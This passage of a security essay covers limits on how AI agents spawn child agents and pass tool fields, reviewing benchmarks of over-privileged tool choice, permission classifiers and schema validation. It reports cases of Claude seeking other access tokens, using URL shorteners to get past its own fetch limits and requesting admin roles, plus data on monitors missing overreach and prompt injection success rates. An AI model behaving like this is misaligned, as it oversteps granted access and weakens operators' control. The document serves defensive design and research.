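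OX Security is more convincing about how easily developers misuse the function. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* accepts that developers are responsible for what they build and notes that GitHub's installation withstood the tests, but argues that so many successful attacks show developers are failing to meet that responsibility. Among other changes, OX Security proposes a setting that developers would have to turn on before the SDK accepts arbitrary commands. A careless developer could still turn it on, but the setting would warn others, and reviewers could search for it.

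OX Security's headline figures are 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations, but downloads measure how widely people use the code, not how often an outsider can set `command`. Its stronger evidence of the danger is that researchers ran commands on six live platforms and reported flaws in ten named products, of which it listed only three as patched.

The MCP project places some duties on products that use its SDKs. It proposed rules for "one-click" installation after finding that some clients ran embedded commands without telling the user. Its security guidance now requires clients that offer it to show the full command, warn that it will run code, and wait for approval. The guidance also recommends running the server in a sandbox.

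Cantina and OX Security both recommend a stricter approach, in which the product keeps a catalogue of approved servers and the user selects one by name. Ana's agent could then request `calendar`, and the harness would look up the program, arguments, environment and working directory itself. The catalogue would have to be somewhere the agent cannot write, or hostile text could make the agent add an entry, as happened in Windsurf.

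## How models and human approvers use the power to grant access

A catalogue of approved servers limits what a model can pick, but many products also let the model choose a child agent's type or tools, or ask to run a command outside the sandbox. An operator who allows this relies on the model to choose no more access than the task needs, and on a person or a second model to notice when it chooses more. In 2026, researchers tested both the models' choices and the approvers' ability to notice excessive access, mostly without an attacker.

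### Choosing between a narrow tool and a powerful one

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks in areas such as databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. Each task comes with six tools, any one of which can complete it. Three are narrow, and the other three are more powerful tools that may use administrator rights, skip a validation step or change many records instead of one. In one task, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The agent can submit an ordinary enrolment through the advising system or use an administrator's tool that forces the entry past every check.

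The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the model called a powerful tool before trying all three narrow ones. Of the 11 models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did this in under 10% of tasks. Six models did it in more than 30%, including the small open models Llama-3.1-8B (55.9%) and Qwen3-8B (64.9%).

Most models were more likely to use administrator rights or skip a safety check than to act on more users or systems than the task required. Qwen3-8B chose over-privileged tools in 87.1% of the tasks where those tools skipped checks, but in 37.4% of the tasks where they acted on more users or systems. If the same holds for spawn calls, a field that turns off a child's permission checks is riskier to offer than one that lets the child access a broader folder.

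### What a failed call changes

In ToolPrivBench, the first call to each narrow tool fails with a temporary error, such as a notice that the service is down for maintenance. A second call to the same tool works, and the powerful tools always work on the first call. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 tasks. It switched to a powerful tool in 13 tasks after trying one narrow tool, and in 35 after trying two.

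In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all 544 tasks on eight models in October. On the three smallest, they also ran a version in which nothing failed. In that version, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of tasks, compared with 70.4% when the first calls failed.

Sandboxes and permission rules make some calls fail on purpose, so a parent agent will often encounter errors when it delegates. If the sandbox stops Ana's child agent from downloading a library, the parent may try again with a child that has fewer restrictions. The benchmark is an imperfect comparison because its errors had nothing to do with permissions and never required more access, while a child that cannot reach the network may need that access.

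The benchmark's own measure also misses many escalations because it doesn't count cases where a model tries each narrow tool once and then uses a powerful one, even though a second try at any narrow tool would have worked. Parkinson and colleagues counted these cases too. Kimi K2.5 overreached in 18.0% of tasks by the original measure, but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 1.5% and 7.9%. Rates also depend on the test setup. Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.9% on the original measure this time, compared with 55.9% before.

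Claude's restraint meant that it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. In most of the others, it tried each narrow tool once, received three errors, then stopped and reported the problem, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools.

### Labels, instructions and training

Parkinson and colleagues then tested whether it helps to tell a model how much privilege each tool has. They added a label to every tool's description, giving its class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. Nothing enforced the labels. They also tested an instruction to follow least privilege, which advised the model to retry at the same privilege level before using anything stronger. The largest improvement was in Qwen3.5-397B:

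| What the model received | Powerful tool before trying all the narrow ones | Powerful tool at any point | Completed with narrow tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The privilege labels cut premature use of powerful tools by 19.3 percentage points, but mostly they only delayed the use of a powerful tool until the model had tried all three narrow ones. With both measures, the model more often retried a narrow tool and succeeded. A control label giving each tool's typical response time did not reduce overreach in any model, so the benefit came from the information about privilege, not the extra text.

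These results are probably better than an operator could expect in practice, because the labels separated narrow from powerful tools perfectly in every task, and the instruction recommended retrying in a test where retrying always worked. Even so, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool in 39.3% of tasks.

Labels also need to come from a trustworthy source. When the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers, two small models still responded to the labels almost as strongly, which suggests that a model will follow labels even when they are wrong. If an MCP server supplied the labels for its own tools, a hostile server could assign a low cost to its most dangerous tool.

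General safety training does not solve the problem, because refusing a harmful request is a different skill from carrying out a legitimate one with little access. Yang, Bu and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to refuse harmful requests. Its score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

Training models to use less privilege worked better. The researchers showed models examples of careful tool choice, then rewarded them for finishing with narrow tools and penalised them for escalating early. This reduced Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% with almost no loss on general tests. However, the narrow tools in training also failed once and then worked, so part of the gain may come from learning that retrying works in this simulator. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal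 and MCP Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach with a small model. Parkinson and colleagues report its finding that a least-privilege instruction helps more after such training.

### What newer models do at a restriction

The models in these tests are no longer the newest, and simulated tools are simpler than real ones, but developers' records show similar behaviour in real work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes an agent that hit a login error during a task and searched environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens instead of asking for permission.

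In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, in most of which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In some, it reached data that a website had placed behind a token or a fee. In others, it used URL-shortening services to get past limits in its own web-fetching tool. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, adds that Claude reused access tokens. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

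These are selected examples, so they do not show how often Claude behaves this way. The fetching case is the most relevant to spawn calls because the limit was part of the model's own tool, and the model looked for a way around it without an attacker prompting it to.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports how often agents using newer models propose actions outside the permitted scope. In November, the team tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Qwen Code with Qwen 3.7 Max on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. When a request named its target, the agents proposed such actions in 0%, 0% and 3% of cases respectively. When it gave only a range of tickets, without specifying whose files or jobs it meant, the rates rose to 31%, 75% and 31%.

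The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the permitted owner, environment and component. In 384 new runs, none of the agents proposed anything out of scope. These agents therefore respect written limits but often guess badly without them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list what is off-limits.

### From choosing tools to configuring a child

None of these tests measures how a model fills in `tools`, `sandbox` or `permission_mode` for a child agent, and no public benchmark seems to do so. Applying their results to spawn calls is an inference, though a reasonable one, since a model that picks an administrator's tool after a temporary error could make the same choice for a child. But unlike in these tests, the parent has to predict what the child will need before any work has started, which could lead it to ask for too much as a precaution.

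Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to assign a cloud role with full administrative control over the account, and an automatic check blocked it.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for its model Mythos Preview, gives the only rate that directly concerns child agents. Anthropic's monitoring found "subagent permission escalation" in fewer than 0.01% of the model's completions. This is reassuring, but most completions presumably contain no spawn call, so the rate per spawn call could be much higher. The figure also excludes any cases the monitoring missed.

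Some tasks have no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines the permissions that Google and Microsoft publish for their online services. This problem affects about 30% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's business services, and 3.2% of tasks in Google's services. For each of these tasks, two or more sets are sufficient on their own, but none contains another, and they allow different operations. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

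### Whether people notice an excessive request

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March account and 97% according to its August account. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high rate does not by itself show carelessness.

Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 paid testers for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in the session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

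The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than Ana would be with her own files. Anthropic also published the figures to support its decision to replace prompts with an automatic check for most users. But the decline over a session fits the usual explanation that people stop reading a question they have answered dozens of times.

Users' decisions seem to depend on what they are asked to approve. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Approving a spawn call is more like approving a plan, because one decision covers everything the child will do. This approval could work well if the prompt lists the child's effective settings, which CodeWhale's prompt left out.

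Many requests never reach a person. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing rules that allow some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts.

### Using a model as the approver

In auto mode, Claude Code sends risky actions to a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks them. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore cannot argue for an action, and hostile text on a web page does not reach the classifier directly. A quick check comes first, and the classifier reasons at length only about actions that this check flags. In March, Anthropic reported these error rates:

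| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Invented data-theft attempts missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The longer look removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Because the 17% comes from only 52 real cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might take a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

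In the August study, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to the testers. The checking models in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code did far worse in tests by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, approving 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions, respectively. These models blocked permitted actions about as often as forbidden ones.

Both findings can be right, because the commands in the August study were obviously dangerous, whereas a typical mistake in the November test was an ordinary deletion of a colleague's files. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that made them wrong was in neither the request nor the tool outputs, so a checker could only have guessed. Stronger checking models approved about as many out-of-scope actions as weaker ones in Codex and Qwen Code. When the researchers stated the rule and repeated the check on the same actions,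 the share that the three checkers approved fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer permitted actions.

A spawn call that grants too much access is likely to resemble the colleague's files more than the dangerous commands. A child agent with a file reader and a shell looks normal, and its access is excessive only relative to its task. A checker would need information about what the task allows to flag the call.

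Checkers can also help against attackers. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against several models. Codex's reviewing model reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, although OpenAI has since released a newer version of the reviewing model. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the classifier had very few to stop, because only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without any checks.

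### Approving a delegated task

The classifier also examines calls that start child agents. A child agent treats its parent's instruction as a user message, so anything the parent asks for looks authorised if only the child's session is checked. Suppose Ana asks for a bug fix, and a misled parent agent tells a child to upload her settings to a debugging website. Claude Code compares that task with Ana's own request before the child starts, and can refuse it.

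When the child finishes, the classifier reviews everything the child did, in case hostile text misled it during its work. If something looks wrong, Claude Code passes the result on with a warning instead of withholding it. The safeguard then depends on the parent's model acting on the warning, even though that model may have caused the problem. The same classifier also checks the individual actions of both parent and child, but Anthropic's published error rates do not separate delegated work from the rest.

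### Letting the model ask, or removing the choice

A field for requesting access lets a model ask for what it lacks instead of abandoning the task. One answer may be enough for it to continue, and the operator has a record of the request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned most of its benchmark tasks when the narrow tools failed, and in everyday use somebody would have to step in each time that happened.

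The model's stated reason is less useful for deciding whether to grant access. When Anthropic gave its classifier the agent's explanations and tool outputs, the classifier did worse on overreaching actions. A written reason may still help someone who investigates later.

If the harness removes the choice, it no longer matters whether the model chooses well or the approver pays attention. This protection is most useful under attack, since many models in the 27-model injection test attempted unauthorised actions. But it also reduces how much work agents can complete. In L3M, agents solved about a third fewer tasks without a shell. *Permission Denied* (2026) offers a way to measure this loss more widely, by running an existing coding benchmark under operating-system limits that every child process inherits.

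The better option depends on whether the operator can state the limit in advance. *SudoBench* (2026), a test of whether agents respect rules about who may do what, supports having the runtime handle every refusal that a program can check. Ana already knows that no child fixing a date parser needs the keys to her production database, so the spawn call should not offer them. She may not know whether the child will need the web, so it makes sense to let the model request access, as long as it cannot grant that access itself and the approver sees both the settings the child would get and the task's limits.

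## How to restrict or remove untrusted fields

Leaving a field such as `credentials` out of the schema is only a start. A model can write a field that no schema offers, and a permitted field can still hold a harmful value. A fuller defence has seven steps:

1. Keep authority-bearing fields out of the schema.
2. Parse each call strictly, so that a value of the wrong type is an error.
3. Refuse unknown fields at every level, including inside each item of a batch.
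4. Turn each remaining choice into a lookup among options the operator has defined.
5. Compute the child's effective settings from trusted configuration and the parent's own settings.
6. Compare the result with the parent's settings and refuse anything wider.
7. Repeat these checks on every path that can start a child, including resumed and retried runs.

Ordinary code can do all of this without asking a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, recommends controls of this type in its June 2026 brief, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. The brief advises placing limits on tools and actions outside the agent's reasoning, where nothing the agent reads can override them, and describes the harness as a natural place to enforce them. It draws on discussions with security experts, contains no measurements, and does not discuss individual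 fields.

### Values the model never supplies

The code that launches a child needs some values that the model has no reason to choose, such as which agent made the call. A harness can supply these as hidden runtime arguments. In the unofficial July copy of *Delegate Tool*, the function that starts a Hermes child reads the current depth and the settings to pass on from an argument called `parent_agent`, which is not in the schema. The code that receives a call picks out `goal`, `context` and a few other fields by name and takes `parent_agent` from the harness, so it ignores any `parent_agent` field the model writes. If the harness supplies no parent, the function returns an error and starts no child.

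Agent frameworks have the same arrangement built in. In LangChain, a developer can mark a tool's argument as injected, which leaves it out of the schema sent to the model, and code fills it in when the tool runs. But hiding an argument does not protect it if the harness later lets the model's fields overwrite the hidden ones, because the model could then replace the real value by supplying a field with the same name.

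### A published schema enforces nothing by itself

PraisonAI can act as an MCP server and offer its tools to other agents. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-472* (2026) describes a critical flaw in this server. The server sent clients a schema for each tool it generated one for, but never checked incoming calls against the schema and passed their arguments straight to the tool's code. Four tools, all on by default, accepted a file name without checking that it stayed inside the intended folder. Hostile text could therefore cause a connected model to write files elsewhere on the user's computer, including files that Python would later run as code.

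The advisory recommends checking every call against the schema and refusing any with unknown fields, wrong types or missing values. When the person who reported the flaw sent an undeclared field, the call failed only because that tool's Python function didn't accept the extra argument. A function that accepts any named argument would have received the field.

Enforcing the schema would not have been enough, however, because it only required text, and a file name that leads out of the folder is still text. The advisory therefore also recommends checking the location the name resolves to and leaving the file tools off unless the operator turns them on.

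Strict mode, which OpenAI and Anthropic offer, makes a model's output fit the schema. A server can't rely on it, because the server doesn't control which model is calling or whether the caller is a model at all.

### What common validators do with an extra field

Most developers leave the checking to a library, and the usual defaults let a call with extra fields through:

| Validator | Extra field by default | Setting that refuses it |
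|---|---|---|
| JSON Schema, a standard for describing JSON | Valid | `additionalProperties: false` |
| Pydantic, a Python library | Ignored | `extra="forbid"` |
| Zod, a TypeScript library | Removed | `z.strictObject()` |

According to JSON Schema's *object* reference page, undeclared fields do not make an object invalid by default. The July Hermes schema keeps this default, so a call with an added `acp_command` would pass validation against it. Pydantic's *Configuration* describes that library's default for extra fields in Python, and Zod's documentation describes Zod's default in TypeScript. Mintlify's copy of the Zod documentation also lists `z.looseObject()`, which keeps extra fields.

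These defaults suit ordinary software, in which a newer program may send fields that an older one does not recognize. Nous Research requires plugins that provide a place to run commands to ignore unknown settings, so that old plugins keep working when Hermes adds settings. Hermes writes those settings itself, but when a stranger writes the fields, the same tolerance can cause mass assignment, an old flaw in web applications. API Evangelist's *OWASP API3 2023 No Additional Properties* traces this flaw to services that accept unspecified fields without validating them. A sign-up form might ask only for a name and address, while the server copies every submitted field into the account, including an `is_admin` field that somebody added.

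Ignoring or removing extra fields protects the launch code if that code uses only the parsed result. But a developer can easily validate a call and then mistakenly pass on the original object, which still contains the extra fields. Refusing the call avoids this mistake because the harness then has nothing to pass on.

Several other defaults matter for spawn calls:

- Pydantic tries to convert a value to the expected type unless the developer turns on strict mode. A harness that expects a yes-or-no value may then accept text in its place.
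- Pydantic checks data when it creates an object, but by default does not check again if code changes the object afterwards.
- A single Pydantic validation call can override the object's own rule on extra fields, so a reviewer has to look at the calls as well as the definition.
- In JSON Schema, `additionalProperties` recognises only fields declared in the same part of the schema. A developer who combines several schemas needs `unevaluatedProperties` instead.
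- JSON Schema can accept field names by pattern, but a pattern matches anywhere in the name unless the developer anchors it. A pattern meant to allow environment variables that start with `LC_` must be `^LC_`, or it will also allow any name with `LC_` in the middle.

Even strict settings have had gaps. Before version 4.5, Zod's strict mode silently dropped a field called `__proto__`, which has a special meaning in JavaScript. Version 4.5 reports it. According to McDonnell, in *Zod 4.5*, a strict object with both an extra field and a bad value now reports both problems, where it used to report only one. This helps an operator reading the log, because the invented field may matter more than the bad value.

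### Every level of the call

A strict outer object can contain nested objects that accept unknown fields. In a spawn call with a list of tasks, each task is an object with its own fields, and so is an `environment` inside a task. LangChain's helper for making Zod schemas strict applies to nested objects only if the developer sets `recursive` to true, according to *interopZodObjectStrict*. Without that option, the harness would reject an extra `permission_mode` beside the list of tasks but accept one inside a task.

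The harness must also decode all of the model's input before checking any of it. As described earlier, the July Hermes code deletes `acp_command` and `acp_args` from every task in a batch. In the rarely used path in *Delegate Tool*, the deletion works only if the batch arrives as a list. Hermes also accepts a batch written as a single string, but decodes it after the deletion step, so the two fields would survive. They have no effect there because Hermes takes the launch command only from trusted configuration.

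Some fields must accept unknown names. For example, a Hermes task can include an `output_schema`, where the model describes the form the child's answer should take and may use any names for its parts. Strict parsing therefore can't apply inside such a field. The harness can still limit the field's size, and it should treat the contents only as a description of an answer, never as settings.

JSON also distinguishes a missing field from a field whose value is `null`. If one function in a harness treats `"sandbox": null` as a request for no sandbox and another treats it as "not specified", the two will handle the child's sandbox inconsistently. Rejecting `null` for such fields removes the ambiguity.

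### Options defined by the operator

When the model does need a choice, it can pick a name whose meaning the operator has fixed. Hermes has an optional plugin that lets the model choose a language model for each child this way. An operator might write:

```yaml
options:
  - name: fast
    description: Lookups and short summaries
    provider: openrouter
    model: google/gemini-3-flash-preview
  - name: deep
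    description: Hard debugging
    provider: anthropic
    model: claude-opus-5
```

According to Nous Research, the model receives only the names and descriptions, never a raw provider, model or key field. It can select `deep`, but it can't send Ana's files to an address it chooses. The same method would work for sandboxes or working folders. The Frontier Model Forum describes a related practice for outside tools, in which developers connect agents through directories of vetted tools but still let users add their own.

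If a task names an unknown option, or includes a parameter that the operator's chosen routing method does not support, Hermes refuses the task and gives the reason. It never runs the task on the default route. If the routing plugin is missing, no child starts. Hermes is less strict about separate working copies, where it falls back to the shared folder without an error.

The other tasks in the batch still run, which is sensible if the error is a misspelled model name. But if one task requests a forbidden permission, hostile text may have misled the parent agent that wrote all of them, so refusing the whole batch would be safer.

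A model can also send a forbidden parameter simply because its schema is out of date. Hermes reduces this problem by changing the schema and the routing together. When an operator switches routing methods, a running chat normally keeps its old options and routing until a new session starts. If a task still includes a parameter that the chat's method does not accept, the refusal names the parameter and explains how to switch. A harness that removes a field without this precaution may keep receiving calls that contain it, at least for a while.

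### One call from arrival to launch

Suppose hostile text has misled Ana's agent, which sends this invented spawn call:

```json
{
  "goal": "Find out why the date parser fails its tests",
  "agent": "investigator",
  "permission_mode": "bypass",
  "environment": {"TZ": "UTC", "PATH": "/home/ana/calendar/bin"}
}
```

The schema offers `goal`, `agent` and an `environment` that may contain only a time zone. The parent runs in `ask` mode, in a sandbox called `project-only`, with tools for reading, searching, editing and running commands. The harness handles the call with this Python code, which uses Pydantic:

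```python
MODES = ["plan", "ask", "bypass"]               # strictest first
AGENTS = {"investigator": {"tools": {"read", "grep"}, "mode": "plan"}}

class Strict(BaseModel):
    model_config = ConfigDict(extra="forbid", strict=True)

class Env(Strict):
    TZ: Literal["UTC", "Europe/Berlin"] = "UTC"

class SpawnCall(Strict):
    goal: str
    agent: str
    environment: Env = Env()

def spawn(text, parent):
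    call = SpawnCall.model_validate_json(text)  # unknown field: error
    profile = AGENTS[call.agent]                # unknown agent: error
    if not profile["tools"] <= parent["tools"]:
        raise PermissionError("The parent lacks a tool this agent needs")
    mode = min(profile["mode"], parent["mode"], key=MODES.index)
    env = {"PATH": "/usr/bin", "TZ": call.environment.TZ}
    return start(call.goal, profile["tools"], mode, parent["sandbox"], env)
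```

The first line of `spawn` finds two undeclared fields, `permission_mode` and the `PATH` inside `environment`, and refuses the whole call. The error names both. If the parent sends the call again without them, the child starts with the settings in the third column below. The last column shows what a less careful harness would have done with the original call by merging it over trusted defaults:

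| Field | Strict parsing of the original | Corrected call | Original merged over defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| `goal` | Valid | Goes to the child | Goes to the child |
| `agent` | Valid | `investigator`, with read and grep | `investigator` |
| `permission_mode` | Refused | `plan`, the stricter of the profile's and the parent's | `bypass` |
| `environment.TZ` | Valid | `UTC` | `UTC` |
| `environment.PATH` | Refused | `/usr/bin` | A folder in the project |
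| `sandbox` (not in the call) | Not applicable | `project-only`, from the parent | The default, whatever that is |

With the merged settings, the child runs without permission checks and looks for programs in a folder that the parent agent can write to.

The subset comparison enforces attenuation for tools, and `min` does so for the mode. Although `min` clamps the mode, both of its inputs are trusted values, so it does not silently change anything the model requested. An unrecognised mode in the configuration causes an error, and no child starts. The example is simpler than a real harness because it gives the parent's whole sandbox to a child that only reads, and it does not reserve a share of a budget.

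### Which value wins a merge

In Python, a developer can combine two sets of settings in one line, and where both contain the same name, the later set wins:

```python
settings = {**trusted, **call}   # the model's value wins
settings = {**call, **trusted}   # the trusted value wins, if there is one
```

Developers often write the first line out of habit, because it is the normal way to let a user's preferences override a program's defaults. In a spawn call, however, the program's values should take precedence.

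Swapping the order protects only the settings that the operator has written down. If the trusted settings contain no `permission_mode`, perhaps because the launch code has a safe default of its own, the model's `bypass` remains after the merge and overrides that default. The operator would therefore have to set every dangerous setting explicitly, including those that a later version adds.

Nested settings cause a further problem because both lines treat `environment` as a single value. In the first, the model's environment replaces the trusted one, so a variable that the operator set to restrict a program disappears, even if the model sent only a time zone. In the second, the model's time zone disappears. Merging nested objects one name at a time keeps both the operator's variable and the time zone, but it also keeps any extra variable the model added.

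The code above assigns each setting once, from an explicit source, instead of merging. A new field in the call therefore has no effect until a developer writes a line that uses it.

### Reject, strip or clamp

A harness that finds a forbidden field or value can refuse the call, delete the field or substitute a permitted value:

| | Reject | Strip | Clamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | No child starts | The child gets the default | The child gets the nearest permitted value |
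| What the harness must know | Which fields it accepts | That the default is at least as strict as the deleted value | Which of two values is stricter |
| Cost of an honest mistake | Another call | The parent may not notice | The child may lack something it needs |

Stripping looks cautious, but deleting a field can give a child more access than the model asked for:

| The model requests | Default | The child after the harness deletes the request |
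|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | A sandbox | Has a sandbox |
| A sandbox | No sandbox | Has none |
| `plan` mode | `ask` mode | Can edit files if someone approves |
| Only the `read` tool | All the parent's tools | Has all of them |

Only the first deletion is safe. Stripping is safe when the default allows nothing that the deleted value would have forbidden:

```
authority(default)  ⊆  authority(deleted value)
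```

The harness can check this only for fields it was built to interpret, so refusal is the only one of the three that is always safe for unknown fields. OpenClaw avoids the case in the second row of the table by refusing calls that request both a sandbox and an ACP program.

*Delegate Tool* describes a milder example in Hermes. If a model sends `max_iterations`, the July code records the value in its debug log, discards it and uses the number in the configuration file. According to a code comment, users should get predictable budgets, and a model's value would only shrink them. A parent that asked for 10 turns would create a child with 50, the default at the time. The extra turns mainly cost money, but discarding a request for a sandbox in the same way would remove a protection.

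Clamping works well when the permitted values have a clear order and the harness replaces any unrecognized value with the lowest. Hermes does this with a child's `role`. It ignores case and surrounding spaces, and changes any name other than `leaf` or `orchestrator` to `leaf`, the role that cannot create further children. A misspelled or invented name therefore cannot produce a more powerful role. The warning about an unknown role goes only to the log, so the parent may expect the child to divide up work among further children when it cannot. The harness could fix this by returning the role that the child received.

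When a call omits the agent type, Claude Code uses `general-purpose`, one of its least restricted types. Replacing an unknown name with the same default would be dangerous, because a spelling mistake would widen the child's access.

Trusted configuration needs strict parsing as well. In the July Hermes code, an operator can turn orchestrators off with the `orchestrator_enabled` switch. The code accepts true and false as JSON-style values or as text, but treats any other type of value as true, so an operator who wrote `0` would leave the role enabled. By contrast, an unreadable depth limit falls back to 1, the strictest value.

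Rejecting unknown fields makes more sense for spawn calls than for edits, because agents make far fewer spawn calls and an unnoticed field in one can do more harm. The best argument against rejection is that models invent fields even without malicious influence, as Ronacher found, so refusing every such call wastes time. For an editing tool, dropping the fields is reasonable, but for a spawn tool, an occasional repeated call is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that restricting agents can make them less useful. A clear error message reduces this problem, because the model can usually correct the call by itself.

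Refusing a field should not automatically trigger a question to the user. The Forum's brief raises the concern that people who click through confirmations provide only "the illusion of oversight". If the operator has already decided that no model may set `permission_mode`, Ana has no decision to make.

### Checking the values that remain

Strict parsing still accepts fields that the model is allowed to fill in, so their values need a separate check. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic traced the code of three toolkits from when the model names a tool to when the tool runs. All three leave that check to developers.

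LangChain finds the tool by name, usually checks the form of its input and runs it. A developer can attach functions that observe the call, but their return values cannot stop it. LlamaIndex also looks up the tool by name and runs it. If the name does not exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model but does not record a security event. Stripe's toolkit lets an operator restrict the permitted actions and the scope of the payment key. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, customer and other details that the model supplied.

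All three let developers add a check, including human approval, so the study reports unsafe defaults, not vulnerabilities. It excludes any checks Stripe's remote server may run.

Such a check matters more for some models than for others, as the 27-model test mentioned earlier showed. Mellafe Zuvic divided the models into 12 cheaper ones, with a mean attempt rate of 0.603, and 15 flagship ones, with a mean of 0.189. The division rests on his judgement of which models suit high-volume work, and he gives no margin of error for the difference. In a related comparison of wordings, GLM-4.7 attempted the action in 28.3% of trials when the hostile text contained a crude request for it, and in every trial when the text presented the action as necessary for the user's task. A request to start a child agent is easy to present that way because delegation is a normal part of the work.

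ScopeGate, the control that Mellafe Zuvic proposes, sits between the model and the tools. It allows a call only if every applicable check succeeds:

1. The operator's policy lists the tool.
2. Every argument that has a list of permitted values holds one of them.
3. Any amount of money is an ordinary number between zero and the limit.
4. An action that must not happen twice carries a trusted one-time key.

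Everything else, including an error in the check, leads to a refusal. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain's normal code changed a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. With ScopeGate in place, the same call failed at the second check.

ScopeGate allowed none of 48 prepared unauthorised calls, including calls with invisible or look-alike characters in names, values of the wrong type and strange amounts. In a second test, a GLM-5.2 model played the attacker for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorised calls, 9 malformed ones and 2 harmless ones, and ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorised calls. This is some evidence that helpful error messages do not guide an attacker past the checks, although 40 rounds is a short attack. In another test, ScopeGate allowed all 10 legitimate calls.

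The prepared calls did find a bug in an early version of ScopeGate itself. Computers have a special value called NaN, "not a number", for results such as zero divided by zero, and every comparison of size with NaN is false. The early check refused an amount if it was greater than the limit:

```python
if amount > limit: refuse()               # NaN > limit is false: allowed
if not (0 <= amount <= limit): refuse()   # NaN is not in range: refused
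```

The corrected version checks that the amount is in range and rejects it otherwise. The same bug could affect a child agent's budget. Pydantic would not catch it, because it accepts NaN and infinity in decimal fields by default. An integer with a minimum and maximum is safer for a count of turns or calls.

Mellafe Zuvic wrote the control, the policy and most of the attacks, so the zeros mainly show that the code does what he intended. ScopeGate always gives the same answer to the same call, so the range of calls tested matters more than the number. He lists longer attacks, timing attacks and interference between several agents as future work. None of the reported tests involved starting a child.

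As published, the ScopeGate algorithm ignores arguments that have no list of permitted values, so an added `permission_mode` without such a list would pass all four checks. A spawn tool would therefore need strict parsing before the call reaches ScopeGate.

The control also depends on the model being unable to change the policy. Mellafe Zuvic requires the permitted values to stay fixed for the whole conversation, so hostile text can't add to them midway. Taken literally, this would also mean Ana has to start a new conversation to tighten the policy.

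### Every path that can start a child

OpenClaw's advisories showed that a check in one launch function can be missing from another. Hermes's July code avoids one version of this problem by building every child, with its settings fixed, before determining whether to run the children in the background. If the background queue is full, it runs the same children immediately, so the fallback cannot change their tools or credentials.

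A retry can change settings unless the harness prevents it. When a Hermes child's provider fails, Hermes may switch to a fallback provider, which sends the child's text to another company. An operator can turn this off for a route by giving it an empty list of fallbacks. If the operator omits the list, the route uses the general one. For children routed by the optional plugin, the result reports which provider and model ran and whether a fallback took over, so the operator can see whether the requested settings were used.

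When a run resumes, the harness may use a saved identifier to find a child's record, but should not treat it as permission to control the child. Hermes applies this rule when a program connected to its gateway sends new instructions to a running child. The gateway accepts them only from the live session that created the child; having the child's identifier is not enough. Hermes deliberately lets code running inside it skip this check, which is reasonable as long as no model-written value reaches that code directly.

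If a harness saves the original spawn call to retry later, it should parse the call again under the current rules. If it saves the computed settings instead, it should compare them again with the parent's current settings, because Ana may have tightened those since.

### Tests a maintainer should run

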